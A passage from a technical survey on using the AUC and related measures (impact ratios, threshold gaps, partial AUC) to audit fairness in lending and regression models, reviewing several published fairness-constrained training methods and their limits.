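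The normalised difference tracked the true amount of discrimination across these settings, while the raw gap depended heavily on group sizes and approval rates. The survey therefore recommends the normalised difference, but accepts the raw gap when the groups are roughly equal in size and approvals are roughly as common as rejections. However, the simulation favours the normalised difference by design, because both the simulation and the measure define the worst case as approving everyone in the comparison group before anyone in the protected group. The simulation clearly shows how the raw gap shrinks, but it is weaker evidence that the normalised difference is the right measure of harm.

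The normalised difference also depends on the relative sizes of the groups. With approval rates of 5% and 1%, it is 0.67 if the groups are equal in size but 0.29 if 90% of applicants are in the protected group, even though each applicant's chances are the same. The impact ratio is 0.20 in both cases, but Žliobaitė advises against ratios because they can greatly exaggerate discrimination when approvals are rare. Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, also prefer differences, which stay between −1 and 1 and are less likely to involve dividing by zero. These are good reasons not to rely on a ratio alone, but a fivefold difference in approval rates is still worth reporting.

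### One score, several thresholds

The AUC of a score does not depend on the approval rate, but the harm associated with a given AUC does. Suppose both groups' scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the comparison group's mean is 0.2 standard deviations higher. The attribute AUC is then 0.556. The next table shows what happens when the lender uses one threshold for everyone.

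| Comparison group approved | Protected group approved | Impact ratio | Attribute AUC of the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86.0% | 0.96 | 0.520 |
| 50% | 42.1% | 0.84 | 0.540 |
| 10% | 6.9% | 0.69 | 0.515 |
| 1% | 0.58% | 0.58 | 0.502 |

The impact ratio falls as the lender becomes more selective, because a small shift in the mean greatly changes the number of people with very high scores. It drops below the American limit of 0.8 when the lender approves less than about 36% of the comparison group. From the second row to the last, the AUC of the decisions moves towards 0.5 while the impact ratio falls from 0.84 to 0.58. *Decision Aids for Addressing the Validity-Adverse Impact Trade-Off* tabulates impact ratios in this way for employers, who face the same problem when they hire a small fraction of applicants.

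### What this means for a fixed cut-off

Some researchers call an AUC of 0.56 a small effect, 0.64 a medium one and 0.71 a large one. *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analyses Methods for Agent-Based Mathematical Models* (2019) traces these values to the psychologist Jacob Cohen's labels for differences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations between two normal distributions with equal spread, and warns against using them blindly. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) recounts Cohen's example of a small difference, the gap in average height between 15- and 16-year-old girls. The scores in the last table also differ by 0.2 standard deviations, but at the strictest threshold the protected group's chances are 42% lower.

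No single AUC cut-off can therefore separate acceptable models from unacceptable ones. An auditor should start with the largest tolerable disadvantage in the actual decisions and work back to an AUC. If the lowest acceptable impact ratio is $r$ and the lender approves a share $a$ of the comparison group, the AUC of the decisions must not exceed $0.5 + a(1-r)/2$. For $r = 0.8$, the limits are as follows.

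| Comparison group approved | Highest AUC for decisions | Highest AUC for scores with equal spread |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.550 | 0.571 |
| 10% | 0.510 | 0.535 |
| 1% | 0.501 | 0.523 |

The limits for scores hold only if the two normal distributions have equal spread. When the spreads differ, the AUC can be exactly 0.5 while approval rates are far apart.

Selective lenders need much larger audits to show that they are within these limits. If both groups have an observed approval rate of 50%, an audit needs about 135 people per group to bring the upper end of the 90% interval for the decisions' AUC down to 0.550. If both rates are 1%, it needs about 13,400 people per group to bring the upper end down to 0.501.

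## Why 0.5 can hide unequal treatment at the threshold

Approval rates can differ widely between groups even when the attribute AUC is exactly 0.5, because the AUC of a score averages over many thresholds, while a lender usually applies one.

### The AUC as an average over thresholds

Suppose no two people have the same score. Let $a(t)$ be the share of the comparison group that scores above a threshold $t$, and let $b(t)$ be the share of the protected group that does. These are the two groups' approval rates at that threshold.

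Now pick a random member of the protected group, with score $Y_p$. A random member of the comparison group outscores this person with probability $a(Y_p)$, so the attribute AUC is the average of $a(Y_p)$ over the protected group. The average of $b(Y_p)$ is the probability that a second random member of the protected group outscores the first, which is 1/2 by symmetry. Subtracting the second average from the first gives

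$$\text{attribute AUC} - \tfrac{1}{2} = \mathbb{E}\big[a(Y_p) - b(Y_p)\big]$$

The expression in brackets is the approval gap at a threshold of $Y_p$. The attribute AUC minus 0.5 is therefore the average approval gap when the lender draws its threshold at random from the protected group's scores. Drawing it from the comparison group's scores gives the same average.

For example, the eight loan applicants from the first section had an attribute AUC of 0.75, so the gap should average 0.25 over the four women's scores. A person exactly at the threshold counts as half approved, which is the usual half credit for ties.

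| Threshold | Men approved | Women approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 50% | 12.5% | 0.375 |
| 66 | 75% | 37.5% | 0.375 |
| 59 | 75% | 62.5% | 0.125 |
| 40 | 100% | 87.5% | 0.125 |

The four gaps add up to 1, so their average is 0.25.

An AUC of 0.55 therefore means an average gap of 0.05 across thresholds for scores, but a gap of 0.10 for a single yes/no decision.

The average also gives little weight to the strict thresholds that selective lenders use. Only 5% of the protected group's scores fall where a threshold would approve fewer than 5% of that group, so those thresholds get a twentieth of the weight. If a lender approves 3% of applicants, nearly all of the AUC comes from thresholds it will never use.

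Most importantly, an AUC of 0.5 does not imply demographic parity, because a gap in favour of one group at high thresholds can cancel a gap in favour of the other at low thresholds. Demographic parity for a score does imply an AUC of 0.5, because the gap is zero at every threshold and so the average gap is zero.

Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon (2020), in *Learning Fair Scoring Functions*, make the same point about fairness rules that require two AUCs to be equal. Equal areas under two continuous ROC curves guarantee only that the curves cross somewhere. In their lending example, creditworthy people from both groups are equally likely to outrank a defaulter, yet a threshold of 0.85 rejects 30% of the creditworthy people in one group and 60% in the other. The rejection rates match at 0.72, but at that threshold about a quarter of defaulters would get loans, which the bank might be unable to afford.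 For the attribute AUC, the second curve is the diagonal, so a value of 0.5 guarantees only that a continuous ROC curve meets the diagonal at some threshold, which may be one that no lender would choose.

### A protected group in the middle

Suppose every member of the protected group scores 50, while half of the comparison group scores 10 and half scores 90. A random member of the comparison group outscores a random member of the protected group half the time, so the attribute AUC is 0.5.

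A lender with a threshold of 60 approves half of the comparison group and none of the protected group. With a threshold of 30, it approves the whole protected group and half of the comparison group. The gaps in approval rates are 0.5 and −0.5, and they cancel in the AUC.

The score also identifies each person's group perfectly, since everyone with a 50 belongs to the protected group and everyone else does not. An auditor who took an AUC of 0.5 to mean that the score carries no information about group membership would be completely wrong.

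On the ROC plot, the horizontal axis is the share of the protected group above the threshold, and the vertical axis is the share of the comparison group above it. The curve rises vertically from the bottom left corner to a height of 0.5, runs across the square at that height, and then rises vertically to the top right corner. Exactly half of the square lies below the curve, although it meets the diagonal only in the middle and at those two corners.

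### Equal averages and unequal spreads

Real scores rarely look like that, but a milder version is plausible. Suppose both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same mean, but the standard deviation is 1 in the comparison group and 0.8 in the protected group. This could happen if the lender knows less about the protected group, for example because its members have shorter credit histories. A model with little information about a person tends to predict a score close to the average.

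The AUC is again 0.5, because both distributions are symmetric around the same mean. The next table gives the approval rates at six thresholds.

| Comparison group approved | Protected group approved | Approval gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98.0% | −0.030 | 1.03 |
| 90% | 94.5% | −0.045 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 5.5% | 0.045 | 0.55 |
| 5% | 2.0% | 0.030 | 0.40 |
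| 1% | 0.18% | 0.008 | 0.18 |

A lender that approves 5% of the comparison group approves about 2% of the protected group. The impact ratio falls below the American limit of 0.8 once the lender approves less than about 25% of the comparison group, and it keeps falling as the lender becomes more selective.

A lender that refuses few people has the opposite effect, refusing 5% of the comparison group and 2% of the protected group. Which group is worse off therefore depends on the threshold, and an AUC of 0.5 does not show this. The same model could pass an audit at one bank and harm the protected group at a stricter one.

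### The largest gap at any threshold

One way to prevent cancellation is to report the largest gap instead of the average. *Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019) defines parity for a numeric prediction as equal rates at every threshold. If a score meets this definition, any yes/no decision a lender makes by applying one threshold to it also satisfies parity.

Olfat and Aswani (2017), in *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines*, turn this into a measure on the ROC plot. A score has demographic parity at level $\Delta$ if

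$$|a(t) - b(t)| \le \Delta \quad \text{for every threshold } t$$

The smallest $\Delta$ that satisfies this is the largest vertical distance between the ROC curve and the diagonal, which is the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. Olfat and Aswani chose a measure that covers all thresholds because someone who wants to discriminate could pick the threshold strategically.

A small $\Delta$ guarantees an AUC near 0.5. If no gap exceeds $\Delta$ in either direction, the average gap can't exceed it either, so

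$$|\text{attribute AUC} - 0.5| \le \Delta$$

An AUC near 0.5 guarantees much less about $\Delta$. In the example with scores of 10, 50 and 90, the AUC is 0.5 and $\Delta$ is 0.5, the largest gap possible at that AUC. If the comparison group is ahead by $\Delta$ at some threshold, the curve passes through a point $(x, x+\Delta)$. Because the curve never falls, the area under it includes a rectangle of width $1-x$ and height $x+\Delta$, whose area is at least $\Delta$. The AUC is therefore at least $\Delta$. By the same argument in reverse, the AUC is at most $1-\Delta$ when the protected group is ahead.

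Auditors should check which gap a report uses. Agarwal and colleagues use the largest distance between any group and the whole population, while Olfat and Aswani use the largest distance between groups. With two groups of equal size, a distance of 0.05 from the population means a gap of 0.10 between the groups.

The largest gap, $\Delta$, fixes the problem of cancellation, but it can't replace the two approval rates when approvals are rare. For the two normal distributions, $\Delta$ is only 0.054, which occurs where the lender approves 18.7% of the comparison group and 13.3% of the protected group. The gap is much smaller at the strictest threshold in the table, even though the protected group's chance of approval there is less than a fifth of the comparison group's. In general, a limit of 0.05 on $\Delta$ allows a lender to approve 5% of the comparison group and nobody from the protected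 group.

Sampling also inflates the largest gap. When the two groups' scores have identical distributions, the sample AUC falls above 0.5 about as often as below it, but the largest gap is always positive. It averages roughly 0.16 with 50 people per group and 0.017 with 5,000. The gap is significant at the 5% level in a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test only above about 0.27 and 0.027, respectively.

### Training a model to close every gap

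Olfat and Aswani also built a support vector machine (SVM) to keep $\Delta$ small. In its simplest form, an SVM computes a score as a weighted sum of a person's inputs, using the weights that best separate two labels, such as repaid and defaulted. The user can then apply any threshold to the score.

Directly limiting the gap in approval rates at every threshold is impractical, because the rates jump whenever the threshold passes a person's score and each threshold adds another constraint. Olfat and Aswani tried a version with a fixed list of thresholds and found it too slow to use except on very small data sets.

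A much easier constraint requires the two groups' mean scores to differ by no more than a small amount $d$. Olfat and Aswani show that an earlier method by Zafar and colleagues is equivalent to this constraint. The two normal distributions above satisfy it because their means are equal. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023) saw a similar failure in practice in *Retiring ΔDP*. They trained a neural network on American census data with a penalty on the difference between men's and women's mean predictions. The means became almost equal, but the distributions remained visibly different.

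Olfat and Aswani therefore added a constraint on the spread. If $w$ is the vector of weights and $\Sigma_c$ and $\Sigma_p$ are the covariance matrices of the two groups' inputs, then the variances of the groups' scores are $w^\mathsf{T}\Sigma_c w$ and $w^\mathsf{T}\Sigma_p w$. The constraint keeps the difference between them small:

$$-s \le w^\mathsf{T}(\Sigma_c - \Sigma_p)\,w \le s$$

This makes the problem non-convex, so a standard solver may not find the best weights. The comparison group's inputs can vary more than the other group's in some directions and less in others. The algorithm uses the eigenvectors of $\Sigma_c - \Sigma_p$ to separate these directions, which splits the difference in variance into one convex function minus another. It then replaces the subtracted function with a straight-line approximation at the current weights, solves the resulting convex problem and repeats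 from the new weights. It converges to a local optimum, which may not be the best solution overall. In practice, the algorithm penalises the difference in variance instead of forbidding it, with a parameter $\mu$ setting the penalty's strength. At $\mu = 0$, only the constraint on means remains.

Olfat and Aswani compared three linear models: a standard SVM, one with only the constraint on means, and their own. The first test used 200 synthetic data points with a correlation of 0.45 between label and group, and different covariances in the two groups. The two groups' score distributions were distinguishable under the first two models and almost identical under the third. All three models still separated the labels.

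The other two tests used real data. One predicted whether professional tasters had rated each of 6,497 wines 6 or higher out of 10, with white and red wines as the two groups. The other predicted whether 1,000 German loan applicants would default, with renters and home owners as the groups. Olfat and Aswani averaged the accuracy AUC and $\Delta$ over five splits of each data set, training on 70% of the data and testing on the rest. Both constrained models had smaller gaps than the standard SVM and stayed accurate. A small penalty on the difference in variance often improved both fairness and accuracy, while a large one generally improved fairness but reduced accuracy.

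On these data, a model can narrow the gap at all thresholds without losing much accuracy. The results are weaker evidence about discrimination, since neither wine colour nor renting is a protected attribute. Olfat and Aswani present the comparisons only as graphs, which makes it hard to judge the size of the improvement.

Equal means and variances do not guarantee parity either. Suppose half of the protected group scores 30 and half scores 70, while 80% of the comparison group scores 40 and 20% scores 90. Both groups have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. At a threshold of 80, the model approves 20% of the comparison group and nobody from the protected group.

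### Checking the thresholds that matter

The simplest check is to plot the ROC curve for the protected attribute. Its height above the diagonal at each point is the approval gap at the corresponding threshold, so a curve that crosses the diagonal shows gaps that cancel in the AUC.

The plot also shows impact ratios. The slope of a line from the bottom left corner to a point on the curve is the comparison group's approval rate divided by the protected group's, which is 1 over the impact ratio. An auditor can draw a line with a slope of 1.25 from that corner. Wherever the curve lies above this line, the impact ratio is below 0.8. For a selective lender, the auditor should enlarge the corner, because a point there may be very close to the diagonal even when its impact ratio is worryingly low.

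The report should then give both groups' approval rates at each threshold the lender uses or might use. *The more the merrier* (2025), a paper on credit scoring, defines independence at a single given threshold and measures departures from it by the absolute gap in approval rates. That is reasonable if the threshold is fixed, but a small change in the threshold can alter the result. Han and colleagues give an example in which one group scores 0.35 and 0.55 and the other scores 0.45 and 0.65. Half of each group passes at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.6 none of the first group passes and half of the second still does.

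Researchers disagree about whether a model should have to satisfy parity at every threshold. In *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026), Charpentier, Denis and colleagues argue that this requirement is often too restrictive for numeric predictions, because it changes them even where the disparity is irrelevant. They note that American lending audits focus on approval and denial rates at the cut-offs in use, and that European pay rules require medians and quartiles. Their method equalises the groups' rates only at chosen thresholds. A related method by He and colleagues (2025) equalises them over a chosen range of scores.

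Charpentier and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data and on crime rates in 1,994 American communities. Constraining a few thresholds reduced the gaps between groups at those thresholds and typically lowered accuracy less than matching the whole distributions did. To check the other thresholds, they calculated the largest gap at any threshold. They warn that badly chosen thresholds may hide disparities outside the monitored range, and recommend repeating the analysis with other thresholds.

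This disagreement matters more for training than for auditing, because forcing a model to satisfy parity at every threshold can make it less accurate, while measuring the gap at every threshold takes almost no effort. An auditor can plot the whole curve and still give most weight to the thresholds the lender is likely to use.

If the threshold might move within a known range, the auditor can check several points across that range. Vogel and colleagues prove that small gaps at closely spaced points imply small gaps between them, provided the score distributions have no very flat or very steep parts. They also tested this on Compas, a data set for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. In the top 25% of scores, where a court might set its threshold for denying bail, a model trained to equalise two AUCs still made slightly more ranking errors against African-American defendants who did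 not reoffend. Constraining the curves at two points, 1/8 and 1/4, aligned the groups' distributions from 0 to 1/4.

### Top-k and partial-area measures

Some decisions, such as choosing a shortlist of ten candidates, have a fixed number of places instead of a fixed threshold. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (Pelegrina and Pelissari, 2026) compares the share of each group that reaches the top $k$ positions. The difference is the approval gap at the threshold that lets in exactly $k$ people, but the paper subtracts in the opposite order, so a negative value means a smaller share of the protected group reaches the top $k$.

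A single $k$ can mislead in a short list. Among the eight loan applicants, the gap between men and women is 0.50 for the top two, 0.25 for the top three and 0.50 again for the top four. Pelegrina and Pelissari also use measures that combine several values of $k$, so the result depends less on any one choice.

A partial AUC averages only over the relevant thresholds. The analyst measures the area under the left-hand part of the ROC curve, for example where the lender approves at most 10% of the protected group, and compares it with the area under the same part of the diagonal. For the two normal distributions, the areas are about 0.0090 and 0.0050. Dividing both by the width of 0.1 gives average approval rates of about 9% for the comparison group and 5% for the protected group. The full AUC is still 0.5 because an equal gap in the other direction at the right-hand end of the curve cancels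 this difference.

The auditor should set the range to reflect how the lender works, and do so before seeing the curve. Gaps can also cancel within the range if the curve crosses the diagonal there. Han and colleagues avoid this by measuring the area between the two groups' cumulative distributions, which counts every gap as positive. Their measure is zero only if the distributions are identical. But it gives equal weight to equal distances on the score scale, so rescaling the scores can change it even if everyone's rank stays the same.

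### Predicting the group from the score

Another check is to try predicting people's groups from their scores. The attribute AUC is a limited version of this test because it covers only one prediction rule, that higher scores belong to the comparison group. A more flexible predictor, such as a decision tree, can learn other patterns.

With scores of 10, 50 and 90, a tree can identify everyone's group with two splits, so its AUC for predicting the group is 1. With the two normal distributions, the best predictor assigns scores far from the mean to the comparison group. Its AUC is 0.57, compared with 0.50 for the raw score. If the score distributions are identical, no predictor can do better than 0.5 except by luck.

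The analyst should fit the predictor on one part of the data and test it on another. If everyone has a different score, a flexible predictor can memorise each person's group and look perfect on the data it learned from. Even on held-out data, a result near 0.5 may mean only that the predictor was too simple or had too little data. *Fair Interpretable Representation Learning with Correction Vectors* (Cerrato, Vallenas Coronel and colleagues, 2022), a paper from a field that tries to remove information about protected attributes from data, notes that it takes much effort to show in this way that the information is gone.

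The choice of predictor can also affect the result. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement* (2025) examines measures that use a classifier's predicted probabilities to assess fairness in regression. These measures were highly sensitive to extreme probabilities, and capping them at 0.99 generally brought the results from different classifiers closer together on synthetic data. An auditor should therefore try more than one predictor and summarise each with its AUC. Because AUC depends only on ranks, a few extreme values have limited effect on it.

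A predictor may identify people's groups from their scores even if no threshold would harm anyone. Suppose the scores run from 1 to 1,000, with one person at each score, the comparison group on the odd numbers and the protected group on the even ones. A flexible enough predictor could identify every person's group, but the gap in approval rates would not exceed 0.002 at any threshold. The predictor's AUC also does not show which group is worse off, so the auditor needs the ROC curve of the score itself.

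### The link to the 80% rule

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, connect this kind of prediction to the American limit of 0.8 on the impact ratio. They measure a predictor of group membership by its balanced error rate, which is the average of its error rate on the protected group and its error rate on the comparison group. Random guessing gives a balanced error rate of 0.5.

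Any lending decision can serve as such a predictor. Guess that everyone who got a loan belongs to the comparison group and everyone else to the protected group. If the approval rates are $a$ and $b$, the guess is wrong for a share $1-a$ of the comparison group and a share $b$ of the protected group, so

$$\text{balanced error} = \frac{(1-a)+b}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}(a-b)$$

*The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) states the same relation by writing the approval gap as 1 minus twice the balanced error, so the attribute AUC of a decision is 1 minus its balanced error.

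At an impact ratio of exactly 0.8, $a$ is $1.25b$ and the balanced error is $1/2 - b/8$. A lower ratio with the same $b$ gives a smaller error. So if a lender's decisions breach the 80% rule, someone could use the same inputs to predict group membership with a balanced error below $1/2 - b/8$.

Feldman and colleagues use this result in reverse to certify a data set. They train a classifier to predict the protected attribute from the other inputs with as little balanced error as possible. If the best classifier's error is above $1/2 - b/8$, no decision based on those inputs can breach the rule while approving a share $b$ of the protected group. For a lender that approves 40% of the protected group, the error must be above 0.45 to certify the data. The auditor doesn't need access to the lender's model.

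The certificate is valid only if the classifier is the best possible, since a weaker one could miss a pattern the lender's model uses. The certificate is also hard to obtain when approvals are rare. If the lender approves 1% of the protected group, the limit is 0.49875, which is almost indistinguishable from random guessing. Feldman and colleagues point out that a company could exploit this by interviewing many people from the protected group without hiring them, which lowers the group's selection rate. When the rate is uncertain, they advise using the lowest plausible value.

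Menon and Williamson remove the dependence on $b$ by weighting the two errors differently. For the 80% rule, the weights are 4/9 for mistakes about the comparison group and 5/9 for mistakes about the protected group. A decision satisfies the rule exactly when its weighted error is at least 4/9 (0.444), whatever the approval rate. A lender that approves 5% of the comparison group and 2% of the protected group has a weighted error of 0.433, just below the limit, even though its impact ratio is only 0.40. The fixed limit is convenient for training a model, but an audit of a selective lender still needs a large sample.

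If the inputs predict a person's sex, someone could build a discriminatory model from them, but that doesn't show that this lender did. To audit an existing model, the analyst should predict the group from the score alone, then compare approval rates at the thresholds the lender uses.

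## Experiments that pushed the AUC to 0.5

Besides using the attribute AUC in an audit, developers can use it during training by accepting only models whose AUC is close to 0.5. Researchers who tried this got the AUC to 0.5. But in one case the two groups' average predictions still differed, and the method used in that case works by setting some predictions to zero.

### Constraints on means and residuals

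The earliest of these experiments, by Calders and colleagues, used the AUC only to measure results. The weights in a linear regression are normally those with the smallest squared error. Calders and colleagues added one of two conditions on the weights $w$:

$$w^\mathsf{T}(\bar x_c - \bar x_p) = 0 \qquad\text{or}\qquad w^\mathsf{T}(\bar x_c - \bar x_p) = \bar y_c - \bar y_p$$

Here $\bar x_c$ and $\bar x_p$ are the average inputs of the comparison group and the protected group, and $\bar y_c$ and $\bar y_p$ are their average actual outcomes. The first condition gives both groups the same average prediction. The second gives them the same average residual, which is the actual outcome minus the predicted one. Each condition is a linear equation in the weights, so a formula gives the best weights.

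The balanced-residuals condition requires a model to reproduce the whole average gap in the data, and Žliobaitė advises caution with it. If an employer has underpaid women, a model that predicts those salaries perfectly has residuals of zero, so it satisfies the condition while continuing the underpayment. A model that instead predicts the men's average salary for everyone treats women and men identically but violates the condition.

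Calders and colleagues also used propensity scores, which estimate each person's chance of belonging to the protected group, to account for differences that legitimate characteristics explain. They tested the methods on crime prediction and on batch effects (unwanted differences between batches of data), and reported that they controlled the attribute's effect in both.

### A constraint on the rank sum

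Chen Zhao and Feng Chen made the AUC itself the constraint in *Rank-Based Multi-task Learning for Fair Regression*. Their model must satisfy

$$0 \le \text{AUC} - 0.5 \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance that the user chooses. Because the group sizes are fixed, this amounts to keeping one group's rank sum within a narrow range. In the earlier worked example with four people per group, an AUC of 0.5 requires a rank sum of 18 for the comparison group. The actual sum was 21, which is 3 too high.

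A rank sum is hard to train on because it jumps when two people swap ranks and is otherwise constant. Zhao and Chen therefore keep two copies of the predictions. In each round, the algorithm first fits the weights without the constraint, but with a penalty for predictions that differ from the second copy. Then, in the projection step, it edits the second copy until the rank sum meets the constraint. The algorithm stops after a fixed number of rounds because it isn't guaranteed to converge.

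The projection step sets some predictions to zero. If a group's rank sum is too high, some of its members get a zero, which moves them to the bottom of the list. If the sum is too low, members of the other group get zeros instead, starting with those who already rank lowest.

When the sum is too high, there are far too many possible sets of people to check them all, so the algorithm numbers the sets in binary, with one digit per person, and searches only near one number. The order of the records in the file therefore partly determines who gets a zero.

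The method also depends on zero being the lowest possible prediction. If a developer standardises the outcomes to a mean of zero, a prediction of zero is average, and the edit may raise someone's rank instead of lowering it.

### Results on four data sets

Zhao and Chen tested the method on four real data sets. One covers crime in 801 Chicago census tracts over 52 weeks, and another covers income in 3,142 American counties over three years. In both, one group is areas with a large Black majority and the other is non-Black areas, so each record describes a place rather than a person. The other two cover the alcohol content of 6,497 red and white wines and the final grades of 1,044 male and female students.

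They also ran both methods from Calders and colleagues, dividing the records into two to five strata by propensity score and applying the condition within each stratum. The table gives the AUC in the data and under each method, with the range across the different numbers of strata.

| Data | AUC in the data | Rank-sum constraint | Equal means | Balanced residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.728 | 0.495 | 0.686 to 0.799 | 0.809 to 0.815 |
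| Income | 0.815 | 0.489 | 0.680 to 0.788 | 0.835 to 0.988 |
| Wine | 0.769 | 0.489 | 0.764 to 0.984 | 0.994 to 0.998 |
| Student grades | 0.798 | 0.507 | 0.559 to 0.589 | 0.860 to 0.866 |

The rank-sum constraint worked as designed. It formally forbids AUCs below 0.5, but three of the four results are slightly below that, presumably because the projection is only approximate.

Only the crime data had a gap of this size to begin with. The income data had an AUC of 0.502, so Zhao and Chen raised the incomes in randomly chosen non-Black records by 75%, which raised the AUC to 0.815. They altered the wine and student data for the same reason. The income experiment therefore shows that the method can remove a gap the researchers added themselves, which is easier than removing one that has built up through schooling, housing and hiring.

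Balanced residuals increased the AUC on every data set. This is expected because the method preserves the average gap between the groups, while predictions usually vary less than actual outcomes. Suppose outcomes in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the means differ by 0.8, so that the AUC is 0.71. If the model explains half of the variance within each group and keeps the full gap, the predictions in each group have a standard deviation of 0.71 and the AUC rises to 0.79.

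The equal-means results are harder to judge. The method deliberately doesn't remove differences between strata, so an overall AUC above 0.5 doesn't show that it failed to do what it was designed to do. On the crime data, its AUC rose from 0.686 with two strata to 0.799 with five. Zhao and Chen point out that a stratum may contain only one of the groups, which makes the results unstable.

### What remained at an AUC of 0.5

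Zhao and Chen interpret an AUC of 0.5 as showing that predictions are independent of the protected attribute. They criticise earlier methods for removing only correlation, but their constraint has a similar limitation, since the AUC can be 0.5 even when the two groups' predictions have very different distributions.

The paper's student results contradict the interpretation that an AUC near 0.5 means predictions are independent of sex. If they were independent, men and women would have the same average prediction. The AUC was 0.507, but the mean difference was still −0.379, compared with −1.949 in the data. Variation between runs does not explain this difference, because its standard deviation across 20 runs was only 0.088. The paper doesn't give the unit, but it is probably grade points, because a gap of 1.949 standard deviations would give an AUC well above the reported 0.798.

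It is also unclear which sex had higher outcomes, because under the paper's formulas the AUC of 0.798 and the mean difference of −1.949 point in opposite directions. The wine results have the same problem. On the crime and income data, the remaining mean differences were small, at −0.010 and −0.003.

Zhao and Chen cite a second measure in support, the impact rank ratio, which divides one group's average rank by the other's. They compare it with the 80% limit from American law. Their model's ratios are all between 0.98 and 1.03, but this is not separate evidence, because the AUC and the group sizes determine the ratio. A rank counts the people below, so if group $A$ is ahead with probability AUC, then

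$$\frac{\text{average rank of } B}{\text{average rank of } A} \approx \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}n_B + (1-\text{AUC})\,n_A}{\tfrac{1}{2}n_A + \text{AUC}\; n_B}$$

The crime data have 13,676 records in the Black-majority group and 27,976 in the other group. For the equal-means model, which has an AUC of 0.686, the formula gives a ratio of 0.702, and the paper reports 0.703. At an AUC of 0.5, the ratio is always 1. With groups of equal size, it stays above 0.8 as long as the AUC is below about 0.61, so this test is not hard to pass. The legal test compares approval rates instead.

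The paper lists a rank ratio of 0.925 for the unaltered incomes. Under the formula, that ratio corresponds to an AUC of about 0.54, so the income data may have been less balanced than the reported AUC of 0.502 suggests.

In Zhao and Chen's tests on synthetic data, the constraint reduced AUCs of 0.902, 0.807, 0.708 and 0.608 to between 0.501 and 0.508. These tests could not easily have shown that two distributions can differ even when the AUC is 0.5, because the two groups' outcomes came from normal distributions that differed only in their means. For such distributions, an AUC of 0.5 implies that they are identical. Using a larger standard deviation for one group would have made the test harder.

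### How zeros repair the AUC

Suppose the predictions before the projection step are 10, 9, 8 and 7 for the comparison group and 6, 5, 4 and 3 for the protected group. The comparison group has the higher prediction in all sixteen pairs, so the AUC is 1. The projection can lower it to 0.5 by setting the 8 and the 7 to zero, which reverses four pairs for each, or half of the total.

The comparison group now has scores of 10, 9, 0 and 0, and the protected group still has 6, 5, 4 and 3. The AUC is exactly 0.5, but the two distributions are very different. Before the repair, a lender with a threshold of 6.5 would have approved all four people in the comparison group and nobody in the protected group. After the repair, it approves only two people in the comparison group and still nobody in the protected group.

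Philosophers call this levelling down, which means narrowing a gap by making some people worse off without benefiting those who were behind. A smaller change, lowering the 8 and the 7 to just under 3, would also give an AUC of 0.5.

The zeros are in the second copy of the predictions, and the fitted weights only move towards that copy, so the finished model would not necessarily give a new applicant a zero. But the model has learned from targets that put some people at the bottom only to change the rank sum, and those people may be as qualified as the people who kept their scores. When the model predicts crime rates, the effect depends on how the forecasts are used. A neighbourhood with an artificially low forecast might get fewer patrols, which some residents would welcome, or less help after burglaries.

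Zhao and Chen present prediction error only in graphs and describe their model's accuracy on the real data as relatively high. Where they had altered the outcomes, error measured against those outcomes is a poor guide to how much accuracy the method loses, because a model that closely reproduces the inflated incomes also reproduces the gap they added. Comparing the repaired predictions with the original incomes would have shown whether the method recovered those incomes or only brought the AUC to 0.5, but they report no such comparison.

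### When thresholds undo a fair score

*Pairwise Fairness for Ordinal Regression* (Kleindessner, Samadi and colleagues, 2021) trains models on the same quantity for outcomes in ordered categories, such as bad, okay, good and excellent. It measures unfairness by the absolute value of Somers' D, which is twice the distance of the attribute AUC from 0.5.

They tested a standard model without a fairness constraint on two data sets. The first task was to predict how recently each of 1,885 people had used cannabis, with men and women as the groups. The second was to predict the crime level of 1,994 American communities, grouped by whether more than 80% of residents were white. The next table converts their results to AUCs, counting whichever group has the higher category as ahead.

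| Data | AUC of the true labels | AUC of the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Cannabis use | 0.675 | 0.645 |
| Crime | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The standard model slightly reduced the gap in one data set and slightly widened it in the other. Training with the constraint reduced the gap in both, but predictions became less accurate as the constraint became stricter. The loss of accuracy was expected, because a perfect model would have had the same AUC as the true labels.

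Kleindessner and colleagues also note that a model which gives everyone the same prediction satisfies the constraint perfectly, because every pair is a tie and the AUC is therefore 0.5. They compared their own models with this one, and with models that give the constant prediction to a random share of people and the standard prediction to the rest. Their own models were clearly more accurate at the same level of unfairness. Any report of a model trained to an AUC of 0.5 should include this kind of comparison, because making predictions less informative is the easiest way to reach that value.

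Their method first learns a score, then chooses the thresholds that divide it into categories. They prove that a score with an AUC of exactly 0.5 can produce categories with an AUC up to 0.25 away from 0.5. In general, if the score's AUC is a distance $\delta$ from 0.5, the categories' AUC is within $0.25 + \delta/2$ of 0.5. The constraint is therefore necessary in both steps. On one benchmark, constraining only the score left about twice as much unfairness as constraining both steps, at the same prediction error.

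The constraint also ignores the true labels. Narasimhan and colleagues suggest this may be useful when the groups are too different to compare legitimately, or when the labelers lacked the expertise to compare members of different groups.

Other researchers constrain the whole distribution of predictions. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) penalises any dependence of predictions on the protected attributes, and *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (2026) requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. Constraining the whole distribution rules out the result in the example with zeros, but Charpentier and colleagues found that it typically reduces accuracy more than constraining a few thresholds does.

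### Guessing race from redacted police reports

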